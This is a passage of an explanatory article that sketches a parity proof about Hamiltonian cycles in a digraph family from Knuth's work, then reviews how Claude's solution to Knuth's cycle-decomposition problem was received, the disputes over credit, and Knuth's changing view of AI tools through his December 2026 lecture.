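Knuth had confirmed the case n = 4 with a search tree of three million nodes. For n = 6 there are about 10^72 candidates, far too many to test one by one.

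Li's proof first shows that a Hamiltonian cycle makes the same choice at all m strings xy with the same y, where x is the first digit and y is the rest. Suppose the cycle saves at xy, which takes it to yx. The only other arc into yx is a bump from (x−1)y, so the cycle must save there too. Repeating this argument covers all m strings.

Each step is therefore a rotation of the string, followed by a second operation that either keeps the last digit or raises it by 1, depending on the other digits. For fixed values of the other digits, raising the last digit moves m strings around a loop, which takes m − 1 swaps. When m = 3 that is two swaps, so the second operation has sign +1 regardless of which values of the other digits cause a raise, and every candidate has the same sign as the rotation alone.

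If the rotation has N loops, called necklaces, it takes 3^n − N swaps. Necklaces that differ from their mirror images come in pairs, so N is even exactly when the number of mirror-symmetric necklaces is even.

For even n, there are n possible mirror axes. Half of them pass through two digits, which leaves n/2 + 1 digits free, and half pass between digits, which leaves n/2 free. Adding up the strings that each axis preserves gives 2n × 3^(n/2). Each symmetric necklace contributes n to this total, so there are 2 × 3^(n/2) symmetric necklaces, an even number. For n = 4, 18 of the 24 necklaces are symmetric and the other six form three mirror pairs.

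So N is even, 3^n − N is odd, and every candidate has sign −1. A Hamiltonian cycle is a product of 3^n − 1 swaps, an even number, so it has sign +1 and cannot be one of the candidates.

A candidate can still come very close. For n = 2, one choice of saves and bumps gives the loop 01, 11, 12, 22, 20, 02, 21, 10, which misses only 00.

The proof works for every m that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. It therefore contradicts Knuth's hint, in the answer to exercise 225, that SB(m, n) has Hamiltonian cycles for all m > 3 and n > 2. The hint is wrong for m = 7, 11, 15 and so on when n is even. Li leaves the general question open for even m and for m with remainder 1.

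In Knuth's problem for even m, the sign invariant that Park found blocks only the Kempe-swap method, because direction rules that Kempe swaps cannot reach can have the sign product a decomposition needs. In SB(3, n) with n even, the choices cannot affect the sign, so the argument excludes every candidate.

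## How the result was received and how Knuth's view of AI changed

Three years before he wrote about Claude's rule, Knuth tried a language model and decided to leave such systems to other people. In April 2023 he was corresponding with Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica. Knuth (2023) thought of 20 questions while cycling home and had a graduate student ask ChatGPT. He later posted the questions and answers online, unedited, with his commentary at the end.

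One question concerned binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose m things from n. Mathematica also gives them values for negative integers, where there is nothing to count, so the values depend on a convention. In August 2025, a reader reported in the Hacker News thread *Knuth on ChatGPT* that ChatGPT 5 Pro now answered this question better, by explaining the rule behind Mathematica's values.

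In 2023, Knuth was unconvinced by the answers. He told Wolfram that he would leave such research to others and spend his own time "developing concepts that are authentic and trustworthy".

Knuth opened his February 2026 note with "Shock! Shock!" He called Claude's result a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and supposed that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". In *Recent News*, he listed the result as the first time that "AI" had greatly surprised him. He put "AI" in quotation marks there and was still doing so in November.

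### The dispute over credit

Some readers thought Knuth had given Claude too much credit. On Hacker News, konne88 found the opening of the note misleading. konne88 wrote that Claude had only generated example solutions, which Knuth then "manually generalized" to a formal proof.

For odd m, Claude's rule was already general when it reached Knuth. The program from exploration 31 takes m as a variable, and Stappers ran it for 45 odd values that Claude had never tried, which he could not have done with a list of examples. Knuth proved that the rule works and counted 759 others of the same kind.

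The description does fit Claude's work on even m, where it had separate solutions for 4, 6 and 8 but no rule connecting them. konne88 had better grounds for complaint here, because Knuth had asked for a construction for all m above 2. He began by announcing that Claude had solved the problem and didn't mention until the fifth page that the even values remained open.

Most of the replies to konne88 were about what counts as a solution. A reader called iterance argued that research aims at insight and that a proof only verifies it. Another, bachmeier, thought that Knuth regarded the construction as the solution. OneManyNone objected that Claude had found an algorithm but no proof.

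In stating the problem, Knuth asked only for a general decomposition, which supports bachmeier. But after Stappers's tests the rule was still a conjecture for m = 103, and Knuth wrote that "a rigorous proof was still needed". Another reader, famouswaffles, wrote, "Claude solved it, Knuth developed the proof for the solution." That agrees with the record if "it" refers only to odd m. Google DeepMind's listing also credits Claude with the explicit construction for odd m.

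A reader called semessier wondered who had the idea of following k as it rises by 2 at each visit to layer 0. That step is part of Knuth's proof, and it relies on layers that Claude came up with in exploration 15.

This doesn't show that language models of the time couldn't prove such a result. As versteegen pointed out in the same discussion, Stappers had not asked Claude for a proof, and he moved Claude on to even m once the program worked. By 6 March, Exocija had a proof of the simpler odd rule from two models, and GPT-5.4 Pro had proved Ho's far more complicated even rule.

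### Was the rule already known, or easy to find?

Another Hacker News reader, miroljub, dismissed the result, claiming that the solution was "part of the training set". Some AI solutions to other problems have turned out to be in earlier papers. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), this was true of 14 of the 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked.

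In this case, miroljub named no source. The closest earlier paper that Knuth's correspondents found is about two paths that share no arcs, and it does not contain a decomposition. Claude's log also reads like a search, with many failed attempts before the rule appeared. This doesn't rule out an obscure precedent, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

zackmorris raised a more interesting objection, noting that the program is extremely short and suggesting that one could find it by trying combinations of operators and functions. This is true once one knows the form of the rule. Suppose that the rule treats layer 0, the middle layers and layer m−1 separately, and uses at most one test in each case, chosen from i = 0, i = m−1, j = 0 and j = m−1. For each case, there are 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 ways to choose a test and a different permutation for each outcome, plus 6 ways to use the same permutation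 throughout. These 126 options per case give 126³, or about two million, rules. They include both Claude's rule and Exocija's, and a computer could quickly test them all for m = 3 and m = 5.

Claude did not start with that form, however, and most of its hour went into finding it.

Kadin2048 (2026) read the note after seeing some "breathless" articles about it and found Claude's part "pretty mechanistic". That description is fair to the simulated annealing but less fair to the changes of approach between the searches. Knuth called Claude's plan of attack "quite admirable".

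### The coaching and the standing of the problem

Readers also disagreed about how much Stappers had helped. On Hacker News, iandanforth summarized the session as about 30 explorations "with careful human guidance". logicprog thought this was an overstatement and compared Stappers to a manager who looks in occasionally to keep the work going. Since none of the coaching that Knuth reports was mathematical, logicprog's comparison seems more accurate. But without Stappers's restarts and reminders, the session might have ended earlier.

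*Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper*, by a blogger, took a position in between. It praised the way Claude had reframed the problem, but called Claude a fast and creative collaborator "that needs hand-holding" and cited its failure on even m as a sign that it could not yet build new abstractions. That failure is the strongest of the reservations, because even m makes up half of the problem and Claude got nowhere near a general rule in two attempts. It also said that Stappers had supplied Claude with his data for m up to 16, which Knuth's account of the session does not mention.

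Other writers exaggerated the result. logdew's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solved a 30-Year Problem* (2026) overstated the problem's age by decades, since Knuth had been working on it for several weeks. Few people had seen the problem, so its difficulty for experts was largely untested.

By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved much harder problems than Knuth's. In November Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and according to Novaknown, no human has read it. By contrast, a patient reader can check the rule for odd m in Knuth's problem with pencil and paper.

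### Knuth's year after the note

Knuth ended the revision of 16 March with a section headed "Over And Out", in which he asked readers not to send him more thoughts about the problem. They should work with like-minded researchers, he wrote, "but without putting me into the loop!" He wanted to return to his chapter on Hamiltonian cycles and to stories he was "much better qualified to write than stories about LLMs". A columnist for TUG, the user group for Knuth's typesetting system TeX, passed the request on to its members.

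But he kept reporting what other people did with AI. In *Recent News* he described progress that Aquino-Michaels had made in March on a question about self-stabilizing systems, which are networks of processors that return to correct operation from any starting condition. Edsger Dijkstra had introduced them in 1974, and in 1985 Knuth and his students tried to improve Dijkstra's methods by using fewer states. Knuth remembered this as the toughest of the fifty or so problems his seminar had tackled. Aquino-Michaels found exact solutions for up to six processors and better bounds for up to ten, using language models as research agents along with Lean's library and SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

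In May, Knuth announced "three more 'AI' surprises". GPT-5.4 had found three improvements to *Signed Skeletons*, a note he wrote in 2020 in memory of the mathematician John Conway. Stappers coached the model again, this time with Tomas Rokicki. Rokicki also improved Knuth's interactive viewer for polyhedra and said GPT-5.4 had helped a lot.

Some of the surprises were Knuth's own mistakes. Soojin Nam, a friend in Korea, used Claude to find a serious bug in SPIDERS, a program Knuth had put online more than twenty years earlier as an especially instructive example. Nam also told him how to fix it.

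### The moratorium on error reports

For more than fifty years, Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books. The first person to find one traditionally receives a credit of $2.56 at the fictional Bank of San Serriffe. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) explains that 256 cents is a "hexadecimal dollar" because 100 in base 16 is 256.

Knuth used to worry that he received too few reports on the most difficult passages. Nobody had found mistakes in some of his hardest exercises, and he suspected that nobody had checked them. He asked readers to write to him even if they had checked an exercise and its answer and found no mistakes. He later had to add another appeal, headed "Help, I'm drowning!", at the top of his news page, where the first was still posted.

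In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that he would not look at any error report submitted after 25 November until he had posted an updated list of known errors for that book. Language models had made his readers so productive that reports were arriving much faster than he could read them. He insists on verifying everything himself, and wrote that "the amount of available time is now less than zero". At first, his list of books open for new reports was empty.

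Knuth concluded from a random sample that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors that other readers had already sent in. This explains the condition he set, since readers who can see an up-to-date list have no reason to report the same error again.

Matias (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that Knuth had "ended" his programme because of "LLM slop". But Knuth calls the moratorium temporary, and he complains about the number of reports and the repeats among them. He doesn't say how many are wrong. Newsroom America made the same correction, writing that repeated reports seem to be a bigger problem than invented ones.

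### The lecture of December 2026

On 3 December, Knuth gave his thirtieth annual Christmas lecture at Stanford, titled "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming". Stanford University's announcement, *Donald Knuth’s Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), said Knuth would discuss his experience with AI tools while writing new parts of the series and revising the old ones. It described the tools as "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago", but now "amazingly helpful". This view is much more favorable than the one in the letter to Wolfram, although Knuth still won't let anyone else, human or machine, decide what is correct in his books.

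The fullest report of what Knuth said is the journalist Hamza Faisal's article *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* (2026). According to Faisal, Knuth showed the audience a printout of a reprimand he had sent to Wolfram. Wolfram had asked him to debug a program that a GPT model had written for MMIX, the computer Knuth designed for his books. Faisal dates the exchange to 2022, but the correspondence Knuth put online is from April 2023.

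Faisal also reports that Knuth felt the world changing around him in December 2025. That would mean his view of AI began to change about two months before Claude's rule. On his news page, Knuth calls the rule his first great surprise, so he may have noticed a general change before any single result impressed him.

According to Faisal, error reports increased sharply from about May. Single emails listed 17 errors, then 91, then more than 200, and as many as 300 reports arrived on some days. Only Faisal gives these figures, and Stanford made the recording private after the livestream. Knuth confirmed the overload in a notice but gave no totals.

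Corrections take time that Knuth needs for new volumes. In *Donald Knuth, Near The End*, a viewer's account of the lecture, hiblick (2026) points out that Knuth has worked on the series since 1962 and has yet to start on volumes five, six and seven. Faisal writes that Knuth spent November trying and failing to keep up with the error reports, and wished people had found the errors earlier.

Some readers now also send AI-generated answers to the research questions in his chapters, and Knuth has added a "BREAKING NEWS" section to his website for them. Faisal reports that in one case an AI agent found a deeper error in one of Knuth's proofs and suggested how to fix it.
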